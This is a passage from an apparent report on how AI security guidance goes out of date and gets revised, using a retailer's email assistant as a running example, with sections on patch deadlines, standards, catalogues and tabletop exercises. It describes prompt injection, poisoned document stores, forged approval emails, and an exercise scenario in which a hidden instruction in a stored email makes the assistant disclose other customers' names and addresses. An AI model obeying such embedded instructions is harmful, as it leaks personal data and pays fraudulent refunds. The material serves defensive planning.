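| Prompt injection | September 2022 | August 2023 (11 months) | NCSC and CISA, November 2023 (14 months) |
| Poisoned retrieval | October 2023 | November 2024 (13 months) | NIST's attack taxonomy, March 2025 (17 months) |
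| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | April 2025 | December 2025 (8 months) | Six agencies' guide for agents, May 2026 (13 months) |

The government documents came out three to five months after OWASP's lists. Three cases are too few to show whether the delay is shrinking, and the dates depend on which publications count. Germany's cyber agency issued a short warning about indirect prompt injection in July 2023, which would reduce the first lag to ten months if a warning counts as guidance. The guide for agents warns about tools whose descriptions lead an agent to choose them, a problem closely related to the Invariant Labs attack but not quite the same. Other early publications might shorten the lags further.

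The table also makes the guides look better than they are, because naming an attack is less useful than recommending a way to defend against it. ETSI's standard came out 39 months after Goodside's demonstration and mentions prompt injection only in its introduction.

### Recommended defences that someone breaks

A guide can still recommend a defence after it has been shown to fail. David C of the NCSC suggests marking untrusted text as one way to make prompt injection less likely. Adaptive attacks have since beaten a defence of this general kind more than 95% of the time. His advice still mostly holds because he never claimed that marking would stop the attack, but a guide that had recommended it as a solution would now be wrong.

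AI guidance also depends on technology that AI security specialists don't control. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of shared model components, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommended digital signatures in their 2025 guidance on protecting AI data. Both measures fail if someone can make two different files with the same hash. In February 2017 Marc Stevens and colleagues produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a US standard since 1995, and described the attack in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*. With such a pair, a dishonest developer could publish the hash of a harmless file and later deliver a harmful one that matches it. The attack does not work on the newer SHA-2 and SHA-3, but replacing an old algorithm is slow. In 2022 NIST asked organisations to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, almost 14 years after the attack.

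ETSI's provision doesn't specify a hash algorithm, so it would still apply if one became insecure. A company's own procedure can become outdated more easily, because a programmer has to pick a particular algorithm and may write it into dozens of scripts.

A larger replacement has begun because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. In August 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, designed to withstand such computers. The retailer can list where it uses cryptography, such as staff logins, connections to the payment software and signatures on downloaded code, and ask its suppliers when they plan to switch. Anyone who reviews an AI guide only when a new attack on AI appears would miss this kind of change.

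### Systems that changed

Six agencies published their guide for AI agents in May 2026, only five months after ETSI published its European standard. The standard defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions", and its list of terms doesn't include "agent".

The use of AI agents affects some provisions more than others. Provision 5.1.4-2 recommends that developers make it easy for people to assess a system's outputs. That works for a chatbot, whose answer someone can read before relying on it, but an agent may already have made a payment by the time anyone reads its explanation. Provision 5.1.2-6, on limiting permissions, applies to any AI system that interacts with other systems, so it covers agents as written.

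ETSI's definition of data poisoning is also too narrow for the retailer. It covers only malicious data added to a training dataset. The retailer doesn't train any models, and its weak point is the document store that the assistant searches. Someone who reads the definition literally could conclude that the retailer has no poisoning risk.

Australia's Essential Eight went through the same process over a longer period. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) first published these eight basic security measures in 2017, building on four mandatory controls from 2012. It now intends to retire the set within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. Chris Horlyck, who heads cyber security resilience at ASD's cyber centre, said the measures date from a time when most organisations ran their own servers. They don't transfer well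 to cloud services, where customer and provider share the work of securing a system.

The replacement could give agents their own chapter, because Horlyck considers prompt injection and the identities of software agents different enough from conventional problems to justify one. For example, one of the eight measures, controlling which programs may run on a computer, stops an intruder from starting malware but does little to stop an approved assistant from using an approved tool to issue the wrong refund.

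### Deadlines that became too slow

A patch is a software update that closes a security flaw. Publishing it also helps attackers find the flaw, so the deadline for installing it has to be shorter than the time they need to develop an attack. In notes on its November 2023 update, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) explains that it assessed how quickly attackers exploit flaws and then told organisations to deal with critical ones within 48 hours. By July 2026, the agency was warning in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that attackers may use AI to develop a working attack within hours. A company that takes the full 48 hours could now be exposed for most of that time.

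The number of flaws has also grown. CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, gained about 29,000 entries in 2023 and about 40,000 in 2024. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* says organisations now face an unprecedented volume of flaws and updates, largely because of AI. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

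| Agency and date | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASD, 2023 | 48 hours | Flaws that the software's maker rates as critical |
| NCSC, 2024 | 5 days | Routine updates to internet-facing systems |
| NCSC, 2024 | 1 week | Routine updates to operating systems and applications |
| CISA, June 2026 | 3 days | The riskiest flaws in US federal systems |
| ASD, July 2026 | "Rapidly", with no number | Flaws of every severity in internet-facing services |

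The NCSC's figures come from The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. CISA's deadline is part of a binding directive for US federal agencies. CISA (2026) issued the directive partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The previous limit was 14 days, according to an analyst in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*.

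When deciding how quickly to patch a flaw, federal agencies now have to consider whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three of these factors are enough to trigger the three-day limit for patching, while *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the limit as applying to flaws that meet all four. When the limit applies, the agency also has to check whether an attacker got in before the patch, which is sensible when attacks can begin within hours.

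CISA and ASD have responded to the same problem differently. CISA wants agencies to fix a few flaws quickly and postpone the rest. At one agency it examined, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. ASD wants organisations to fix flaws of all severities quickly if they affect an internet-facing service, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. It also asks boards to accept brief outages and the occasional faulty patch. A retailer with two programmers could hardly follow ASD's advice by hand, but it could turn on automatic updates for its web server and make sure it can undo them.

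A shorter deadline helps only if organisations can meet it. Paubox, an email security company, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fix one was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred federal agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable.

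ETSI sets no deadline for security updates. Its provision 5.4.1-1 requires developers to supply them "where possible", so there is no time limit to shorten later, but customers also can't tell when an update is late.

### Old references and new names

ETSI's standard refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy for help with threat modelling, although NIST published a new edition in March 2025, nine months before the standard came out. The standard began as a technical specification in April 2025, and ETSI did not update the reference when it put the text through a European approval procedure from September to December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, by which time the newer edition of the taxonomy was 18 months old.

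Under ETSI's rules, a reference to a particular edition means that edition only, while a reference without a date or edition means the latest version. ETSI cites MITRE's catalogue of mitigations without a date, so the reference stays current. But it cites a particular edition of NIST's taxonomy, so a reader who follows that reference misses the research from 2024 on poisoning document stores, which is the part of the taxonomy the retailer most needs. The reference list also still includes a draft of NIST's AI risk framework alongside the final version, and a trial version of OpenAI's safety framework that OpenAI has since replaced. None of these references is necessary for conformance, so the outdated ones affect only readers who rely on them for advice.

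Other documents stay in force for so long that people keep using them after they are replaced. NIST published the second revision of its incident response guide on 6 August 2012, and Nelson and colleagues replaced it on 3 April 2025, more than twelve and a half years later. The replacement took a year to go from draft to final version. The Coalition for Secure AI still based its 2025 framework on the incident response phases from the 2012 revision.

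Recommendations can also become outdated when institutions change. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, so a plan that tells staff to contact the institute may list contact details that no longer work, even if its technical advice is sound.

The most visible change of name came from the US order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed a project that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST plans five sets of controls, two of them for agents, and the new name doesn't change what they will cover. NIST didn't revise its earlier publications, so the concept paper and the first outline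 still use the old name.

In practice, the main difficulty is searching. According to the text in the Hindustan Times, the order exempts laws as well as older documents, so a company has to search for both terms. Even a single document can appear under both. The Canadian title of the October guidance on tokens uses "AI", while *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) describes the same advice as covering "SI tokens". An automated search for new guidance on "AI" could miss the US version.

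### Advice that has lasted

Some recommendations have remained useful. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege in 1975, and the agencies' guide for AI agents still relies on it. In July 2026 ASD told large organisations to give accounts on internet-facing services only the access they need, to identify those services every day, and to keep recent, tested and protected backups. The NSA also included network inventories among the basics in its guidance on AI-enabled attacks that summer, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies that they don't need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves and should fix neglected fundamentals first.

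These measures last because they don't depend on how an attack works, whereas a filter has to recognise wording that attackers can change. A limit on the refund tool works the same way whether the assistant was deceived by white text, a poisoned document or a trick not yet invented. New attacks don't make an inventory of the company's own system outdated, and a clean backup is useful after almost any kind of damage.

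The steps needed to follow the advice do change. In 2012, least privilege mostly meant giving fewer employees administrator accounts, while for an agent it can mean issuing a credential that expires after one task. A company that updated its inventory once a year would fall far short of ASD's daily check. Backups are also harder, because the retailer can save its prompts and documents but not the rented model. If the AI developer retires the version that worked, the retailer can't restore it.

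General advice is also harder to test. It is easy to check whether a company installed a patch within 48 hours. But to check whether an assistant has only the permissions it needs, someone has to decide what it needs, and a programmer and an auditor may disagree. General advice therefore gives leaders little basis for the confidence that the five countries' cyber agencies called for in June. The agencies' statement told leaders that having controls is not enough and that they must be confident the controls will work in a real incident, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*.

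Updating a precise requirement makes old and new results hard to compare. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 25% of Australian federal bodies reached the second level of the Essential Eight in 2023. ASD then made that level more demanding, partly by adding the 48-hour limit. The share was 15% in the next survey and 22% in 2025. Australian agencies may have been better protected in 2025 than in 2023 despite their lower scores.

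## How guidance is revised

Standards bodies revise their guidance by drafting changes and voting on them. Government agencies reissue a guide or publish a supplement, and maintainers of open catalogues update them whenever they have something to add. A new edition of a guide makes work for everyone who used the old one.

### Drafts and votes

ETSI first published its AI standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, which one of its committees can approve. To become a European Standard, the text also needed the approval of national standards bodies, which voted from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI adopted the text on the day voting closed and published it the same month. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

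Companies that sell in several countries get one text this way, but they have to wait for it. Almost 13 months passed between the opening of the vote and the last national deadline, not counting the drafting. If ETSI decided to add prompt injection to the attacks named in its provision on threat modelling and the vote opened in December 2026, the same timetable would put the last national deadline around the end of 2027. Companies could still use the new wording as soon as ETSI published it.

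Voting doesn't catch every mistake either. The definition of end-users in the final standard still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently a leftover from the British code of practice that ETSI based the text on.

Other formal standards are still in preparation. *prEN 18282* (2026), a European standard on AI cybersecurity meant to support the EU's AI Act, was a draft in May 2026. ISO, the international standards body, lists ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, as "under publication".

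### New editions and supplements

Agencies don't need an international vote to revise a guide, but they can still leave one unrevised for years, as NIST did with its incident response guide. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces that guide back to a 1991 publication.

A supplement is quicker to publish than a revision because the agency leaves the original unchanged. Singapore added its advice on agents this way, and the October 2026 guidance on tokens is also a separate document. Readers then have to combine the documents themselves. A retailer that started with the 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA now also needs the 2026 guide for agents and the advice on tokens, and the 2023 guidelines can't refer to either because they were published earlier.

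Consultation takes up much of the time needed to revise guidance. NIST is developing a Cyber AI Profile, which will apply the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It held a first workshop in April 2025, released a preliminary draft in December and held another workshop in January 2026. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and the agency scheduled further working sessions for the spring. NIST published Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026) in August, eight months after the draft.

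### NIST's plan for incident response

NIST has also published a plan, Internal Report 8621, for revising its incident response guide, SP 800-61. The plan is based on NIST's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It proposes adding a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm.

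Splitting the guide seems sensible because NIST could finish Part A without waiting for Part B, where security teams have less experience. Part A has unsettled questions too. Nelson points out that AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving someone, or a tool that lets an attacker or defender do more. Only the first fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA, so NIST still has to decide what to tell response teams about attacks in which only the attacker uses AI.

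NIST also plans a standing community of practitioners, who would share lessons from incidents and could hold workshops and tabletop exercises. A separate group would discuss how to monitor and contain highly capable agents. Other work may lead to an update of NIST's log management guide, SP 800-92, and to voluntary principles for incidents in which an agent goes beyond its task during training or testing.

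The plan sets no deadlines, so the retailer would be unwise to postpone its own incident plan until Part A appears.

### Catalogues that change continuously

MITRE launched ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in 18 different months from then until October 2025, or about one every three months. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

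The OWASP AI Exchange is an online guide to AI security that began in October 2022. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub. Contributors must disclose any connection to tools or articles they cite, and any substantial use of AI. The two versions of the Exchange's *AI Security Overview* compared below are about a year apart.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques | 112 | 170 |
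| ATLAS mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| ATLAS case studies | 33 | 57 |
| AI Exchange pages | More than 200 | 383 |
| AI Exchange authors | More than 70 | More than 170 |

The 2025 figures for ATLAS are from September. The later figures come from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. Its total of 170 presumably includes sub-techniques. ATLAS had 140 techniques and sub-techniques by November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, so nearly half of the increase came in the first two months.

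ATLAS gained 58 attack entries but only nine mitigations. That may be because the same few controls work against many attacks, or because nobody has found a defence against some of the new ones, but we can't tell which from the counts.

In September 2025 MITRE began to label each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker used it against an AI system. The labels help a small company more than another 50 entries would, because its staff can start with attacks that criminals have already tried.

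Frequent changes also cause problems for people whose work relies on an older version. The same September release renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a tester who searches for the old name may miss the entry. MITRE made a bigger change to ATT&CK, the catalogue for conventional attacks, in April 2026, when it split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in two (*Updates*, 2026). A company that had sorted years of incidents under that heading would have to sort them again. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study that links software flaws to attack techniques, had to convert all its identifiers to a single version of ATT&CK before it could compare them.

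OWASP revises its top-ten list for language models less often. The editions of August 2023 and November 2024 were 15 months apart, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the next one in September 2026, 22 months later. Between editions, OWASP publishes a quarterly roundup that matches new incidents to the current lists.

Continuous and formal revision also inform each other. Volunteers from the OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to the EU standard prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, and the Exchange credits 17 people with reviewing the EU standard in summer 2026. The *AI Exchange Charter* states that the project aims to drive standards rather than set one. A new attack can therefore be added to the Exchange within days and, if the committee agrees, to the formal standard at its next revision.

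### From an incident to a new recommendation

Revisions are most useful when they draw on what attackers have done. In February 2026 MITRE investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team matched the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on and which can stop several attacks at once if blocked. MITRE has also produced its first rapid-response report, a faster format for analysing new incidents. The AI Exchange handles incidents less formally. For example, one volunteer added a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face to its advice on isolating agents.

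The fraud with the old tracking number would probably never improve anyone's guidance, because the retailer told only the AI developer about it. For that to happen, the developer would have to pass the case on, somebody would have to connect it with similar frauds at other shops, and a maintainer would have to write it up.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes sharing from reporting. Companies, researchers and governments share information continuously, whereas a report is a formal notice to an authority after an incident. The Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, presumably because lawyers would then advise companies not to share. It also warns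 against deadlines that leave no time for analysis. A company that files a report on the first day might know that a refund went wrong but not that the payment software accepted a number from an email without checking it.

Privacy is another obstacle. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict between protecting sensitive information and keeping the prompts, outputs and records of tool use that contain it for investigators. The retailer can remove names and addresses from a fraudulent email fairly easily, but a hospital would find it much harder to do the same with a conversation about someone's illness.

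An organisation's own incident plan may stay the same even if a publisher updates its guide. Robert Saul, who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, wrote in a talk abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their incident plans.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among the projects they considered, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. Trusted channels between competing companies take a lot of effort to build.

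### A hub for finding the current version

The resource hub that ranked first for cost-effectiveness would use review dates and warnings to help readers avoid outdated documents, though it would not revise any guidance itself. For example, readers of ETSI's standard could learn from the hub that NIST has replaced the attack taxonomy the standard cites.

This would need steady funding. If the hub had 200 entries and an editor spent an hour on each twice a year, the reviews would take 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. If the funding stopped, readers could at least see from the review dates that nobody had checked the entries recently.

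The AI Exchange already does part of this work. It supplies content to OpenCRE, a catalogue that links related requirements across security standards. Gekker and colleagues' formula lowers a project's score when others are already working on the same thing, so the Exchange's growth weakens the case for a separate hub. Adding review dates for outside documents to the Exchange might be cheaper than building one. But the Exchange is also a guide, which its editors describe as "THE source on AI security", so they would have to be fair to competing guides.

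### Fixed texts and fresh ones

Some readers need a document that stays the same. An auditor checking a retailer's system has to use the wording that applied when the retailer built it. A buyer who writes a standard into a contract wants to know what the supplier has promised, and a shop with two programmers can't reread 383 pages every month. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report that participants at a workshop on NIST's Cyber AI Profile also raised stability over time as a theme.

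MITRE's *Version History* lists when each version of ATT&CK was current and keeps old versions online, so an auditor can look up what version 18.1 contained in March 2026. The AI Exchange changes continuously but offers a PDF snapshot. A contract can name an ATT&CK version or an AI Exchange snapshot, but someone still has to decide when to move to a newer one.

Publishers often compromise by separating stable principles from a dated annex that they can replace. ETSI similarly puts implementation examples in a technical report, TR 104 128, which it can update without a national vote. Singapore publishes its principles and its suggested controls as separate documents.

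The compromise works only if the publisher puts the right material in each part. Least privilege belongs in the principles, since it has lasted for half a century. Definitions that depend on current technology and lists of attacks belong in the annex. ETSI put both in the main text, including its narrow definition of data poisoning, so it can't correct them without revising the standard itself.

Whether the annex is binding also matters. A company short of time can ignore an optional annex. If the annex is compulsory and the standard refers to it without a date, the latest version applies automatically under ETSI's rules, and a supplier could break a contract without changing anything. A transition period would avoid this. For instance, a contract could require the annex in force on the day of signing and give the supplier six months to adopt any replacement. With a transition period, the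 compromise is better than either a fixed standard or a constantly changing catalogue, provided somebody pays to keep the annex up to date.

### A review rule for the email assistant

The retailer can decide when to review its own documents. ETSI requires organisations to review their AI security training regularly and to maintain their incident plans, but it doesn't specify how often. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends security assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. A year is too long between reviews for an assistant that can pay out money. The retailer already repeats its refund test every three months, so it could review its threat model, incident plan and test emails at the same time.

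Some events can't wait for the next quarterly review.

| Trigger | What the retailer reviews | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The AI developer replaces the model | All security tests | Before switching |
| Someone changes a tool, a permission or the system prompt | Threat model and affected tests | Before the change goes live |
| An incident or a near miss | Threat model, incident plan and regression tests | Two weeks after it ends |
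| MITRE marks a relevant technique as "realized", or OWASP publishes a new list | Threat model and test emails | One month |
| A publisher replaces a guide that the retailer follows | Internal procedures and contracts that cite it | Next quarterly review |

The first two triggers follow from ETSI's provisions. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling when a setting or configuration option changes, and provision 5.4.1-2 recommends new tests after a major update. The other three depend on someone watching for news, so the rule needs an owner. At the retailer this could be the security analyst, with the programmer as deputy. The owner must be allowed to delay a change until the tests are finished, because otherwise sales will always seem more urgent than testing in a busy week.

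The owner also keeps a change log. ETSI recommends one for system prompts, and the retailer can extend it to everything the rule covers. The entries here are invented.

| Date | Reason | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Quarterly review; new advice on token attacks | Limited message length and tokens per sender | The assistant's software rejected a 100,000-token email |
| 19 November | New model version | None | 300 refund emails, no payments |
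| 1 February | Quarterly review | Removed a filter that blocked emails containing "supervisor" | 300 emails with forged approvals, no payments |

The November entry is worth keeping even though nothing changed, because it shows an auditor that someone ran the tests. New attacks keep giving companies reasons to add controls, so each quarterly review should also include a check for controls the retailer can drop. In February it dropped the word filter, which had been blocking genuine complaints from customers who wanted to speak to a supervisor. The payment software stopped the forged approvals without the filter. If a later model or tool change makes the forged emails work again, the analyst can find the old filter in the log and restore it the same day.

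## How plans are rehearsed in exercises

The people named in the retailer's incident plan may never have tried to follow it, even though quarterly reviews keep it up to date. An exercise lets them try it before an attack happens. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions in an invented incident without touching the real system.

### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers start with a few objectives. These should be specific enough for them to work out what the scenario needs and who has to attend. "Find out whether staff can stop refunds while the incident lead is away" is much better than "Test our incident response", which is too broad to be useful.

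The scenario has a starting situation and a cause that the players don't know. A facilitator reads out the situation, then adds new information at set times, such as a complaint, a strange log entry or a call from a journalist. Each addition, called an inject, should require a decision, because players who are only given more background tend to just discuss it.

Players do their real jobs in the exercise, so the legal adviser gives the legal advice. Observers write down who decided what, when, and on what information, but don't help the players. Someone who knows the hidden cause of the incident has to answer technical questions, such as what a log search would find. For an AI system, that person should decide beforehand what happens if the players repeat a suspicious request, since a real model's answers vary.

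After an exercise, the participants discuss what went wrong while they still remember it. The organisers then write an after-action report that gives each problem a remedy, an owner and a deadline. An internal report can be blunter than a published one such as CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), whose executive summary includes a section on key achievements.

Companies can use templates for some of the material. CISA (2024) offers a package for financial services that includes a situation manual, the document that players read. The organisers fill in the company's name and the title and date of the exercise.

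In a live drill, by contrast, staff respond to a simulated attack with their usual tools.

| | Tabletop exercise | Live drill |
|---|---|---|
| What staff do | Describe their decisions | Carry them out |
| Warning | Staff know the date | Sometimes none |
| Problems it finds best | Unclear authority, missing contacts, gaps in the plan | Overlooked alerts, missing skills, controls that fail |
| Main drawback | People may describe what they ought to do instead of what they would do | It can disrupt real work |

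Some exercises are far larger than one a retailer would run. CISA (2022) reported that its Cyber Storm VIII simulation lasted three days and involved more than 2,000 people from about 200 organisations.

### CISA's two AI exercises in 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Microsoft hosted the four-hour exercise in Reston, Virginia, and more than 50 AI experts took part, according to CISA. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, from AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, and from government bodies including the FBI and the NSA. CyberScoop (2024) reported that the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies observed.

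The players worked through an attack on a system that relied on AI and how their organisations would share information about it. CISA kept the details private at the time, which is standard practice, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It later released this first scenario on its page for the series, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

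That page lists CISA's four objectives for the exercises: to explore what information the participants could share, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, find weaknesses in industry and government plans, and assess what each needs from the other.

The clearest result of the four-hour exercise, which involved 50 experts, was a better list of contacts. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told Axios that CISA had learned whom to call at the companies after an AI incident, and that the companies had learned whom to call in government. This result is modest, but it is much better to have such a list before an attack begins.

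Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in September 2024. Participants tested a draft of the JCDC's playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. They included critical infrastructure operators that were not AI developers but were building AI into their own systems and would later have to use the playbook. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, according to CISA.

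The playbook appeared in January 2025, slightly later than planned. CISA credited the exercises with helping to refine it, but in its announcement it didn't identify any passage that had changed. The title changed from "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", which CISA had used in June 2024, to "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", though CISA didn't link this change to the exercises. The published playbook covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents, which is sensible because a company can then report a flaw before anyone exploits it.

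Other organisations would have learned more from a list of what went wrong. They can use the scenario to run the same exercise, but they can't learn from it which decisions caused the experts trouble.

### Exercises without an attacker

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In the scenario Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. The players need the tool to check a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. Nobody has attacked the tool, so a plan written only for break-ins might not cover the problem.

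In-Q-Tel had reason to choose such a scenario, because its 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 found that 95% involved no attacker. The figure predates today's agents and omits attacks that never became public, so the retailer can't conclude from it that attacks are rare. But it is a good reason to hide the cause from the players at the start, since people responding to a real incident wouldn't be told the cause either.

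Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Every AI system should therefore have a short-term containment plan before deployment that explains what to do with the system in the meantime. A facilitator can test this plan by withholding the cause, so that the players have to choose whether to leave the system running, restrict it or stop it. If they suspect an attacker, they also have to decide whether to watch for a while or intervene at once. Brennen wants an organisation's policy to address this question too.

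An exercise about AI may also have little to do with the security of AI systems. FS-ISAC (2024), an association through which financial firms share threat information, invited members to a half-day exercise that October. In its scenario, attackers use deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine public confidence in financial firms. A bank could learn a lot from this about handling a panic, but little about how to respond if someone manipulated its own chatbot.

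### Playbooks in use

Exercises often show that a plan is hard to follow. Two studies have looked closely at incident response playbooks, but both cover general incident response rather than attacks on AI systems.

In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues worked with two US organisations that had never used playbooks. Twelve employees each wrote two playbooks, one for an attacker who guesses passwords and one for an attacker with a stolen login. Each employee used both NIST's 2012 incident response guide and IACD, a method that produces flowcharts and was developed with US government agencies. A playbook took an average of 42 minutes to write with the NIST guide and 33 with IACD.

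Three experienced security managers graded the 24 playbooks and judged 11 too vague to use in an incident. Every playbook in the lower-scoring half lacked essential communication details, such as whom to inform and how to reach them. Several playbooks disabled accounts automatically during an attack, which could have locked out the administrators trying to stop it.

One of the organisations then adopted two of the best playbooks, and the researchers arranged three live drills without warning the technicians. A trusted employee played the intruder. Anyone who noticed the attack learned immediately that it was an exercise, but not that the researchers were studying the playbooks.

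| Drill | Simulated attack | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Password guessing | Two people noticed within 12 minutes and traced the attack within an hour | One person missed at least 19 alerts and reported the attack after 335 hours |
| January 2020 | Stolen login | One person resolved it in 65 minutes | The same person hadn't noticed after 11 days |
| March 2020, with revised playbooks | Stolen login | Did not take part | Two people noticed within 5 minutes and finished in 90 and 104 minutes |

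The experienced employees mostly credited their own knowledge. One said that at some point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". The junior technician had the same playbook but didn't know what an alert would look like on the new dashboard, and so couldn't tell when to use it.

After the second drill, the staff added exact commands, click-by-click instructions and clearer titles. They also walked through both attacks in a tabletop exercise and found that the instructions on communication were still too vague. They then wrote short sheets listing what to report to whom. Managers encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. In the third drill, both junior technicians finished within the researchers' limit of 140 minutes. The researchers took this limit from a security firm's estimate of how soon many intruders extend their access.

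The tabletop exercise alone can't explain this success, because the organisation changed several things at once and one of the two technicians had been through the earlier drills. The other had joined only two weeks before, so those drills can't explain that person's success, but two people are a very small sample. A year later, the organisation had written seven more playbooks and was using its playbooks in monthly training, but it had been too busy to hold another drill.

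Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, examined many more playbooks but didn't watch anyone use them. The submitted version, included in Schlette's *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), covers 1,221 shared playbooks from 14 sources, an online survey of 147 people and interviews with nine security professionals.

The shared playbooks had a median of 10 steps, and software carried out about 97% of all steps. Only 5.5% of the steps were for countering an attack, for example by blocking an address, and 27.5% were for investigating it. Most of the others directed the workflow, processed data or updated tickets. In the survey, by contrast, about three quarters of the organisations with playbooks had written them as text, mainly to document their procedures.

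Forty per cent of respondents used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of those respondents had modified them. One interviewee said that shared playbooks never fit because they are too generic or too specific to certain products. An organisation's technology, internal rules and staffing all affected what its playbook had to contain. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks, and most of the interviewees worked for large companies based in Germany. Small firms may differ, but they would probably have to change a downloaded playbook at least as much, since many lack the security teams and software it assumes.

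A retailer could start with the Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection, but it should rehearse its own version before relying on it. A walk-through would quickly reveal any steps that refer to software the retailer doesn't own or a manager it doesn't have.

### An exercise for the email assistant

The following exercise takes two hours and is meant to show whether staff can contain a problem without the incident lead, whether they can find the evidence, and whom they contact. The players are the deputy incident lead, the security analyst, a programmer, the customer service manager and the legal adviser. A second programmer facilitates. The incident lead observes but may not speak.

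Only the facilitator knows the cause. An employee has saved a customer's email in the document store as a useful example without reading it to the end. Below an old conversation, the email contains an instruction for the assistant to quote other saved emails in full. Some of those emails still include names and addresses.

| Time | Event | Decision tested | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
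| Start | It is Friday at 17:40 and the incident lead is on a plane. A customer complains that the assistant's reply contains a stranger's name and address. | Who declares an incident? | Minutes until someone does, and whether the others accept that person's authority |
| 20 minutes | The analyst sends the customer's message to a test copy five times and gets five normal replies. Two more customers complain. | Do staff stop the whole assistant, one part of it or nothing? | What they stop, who approves it, and whether anyone copies the document store before changing it |
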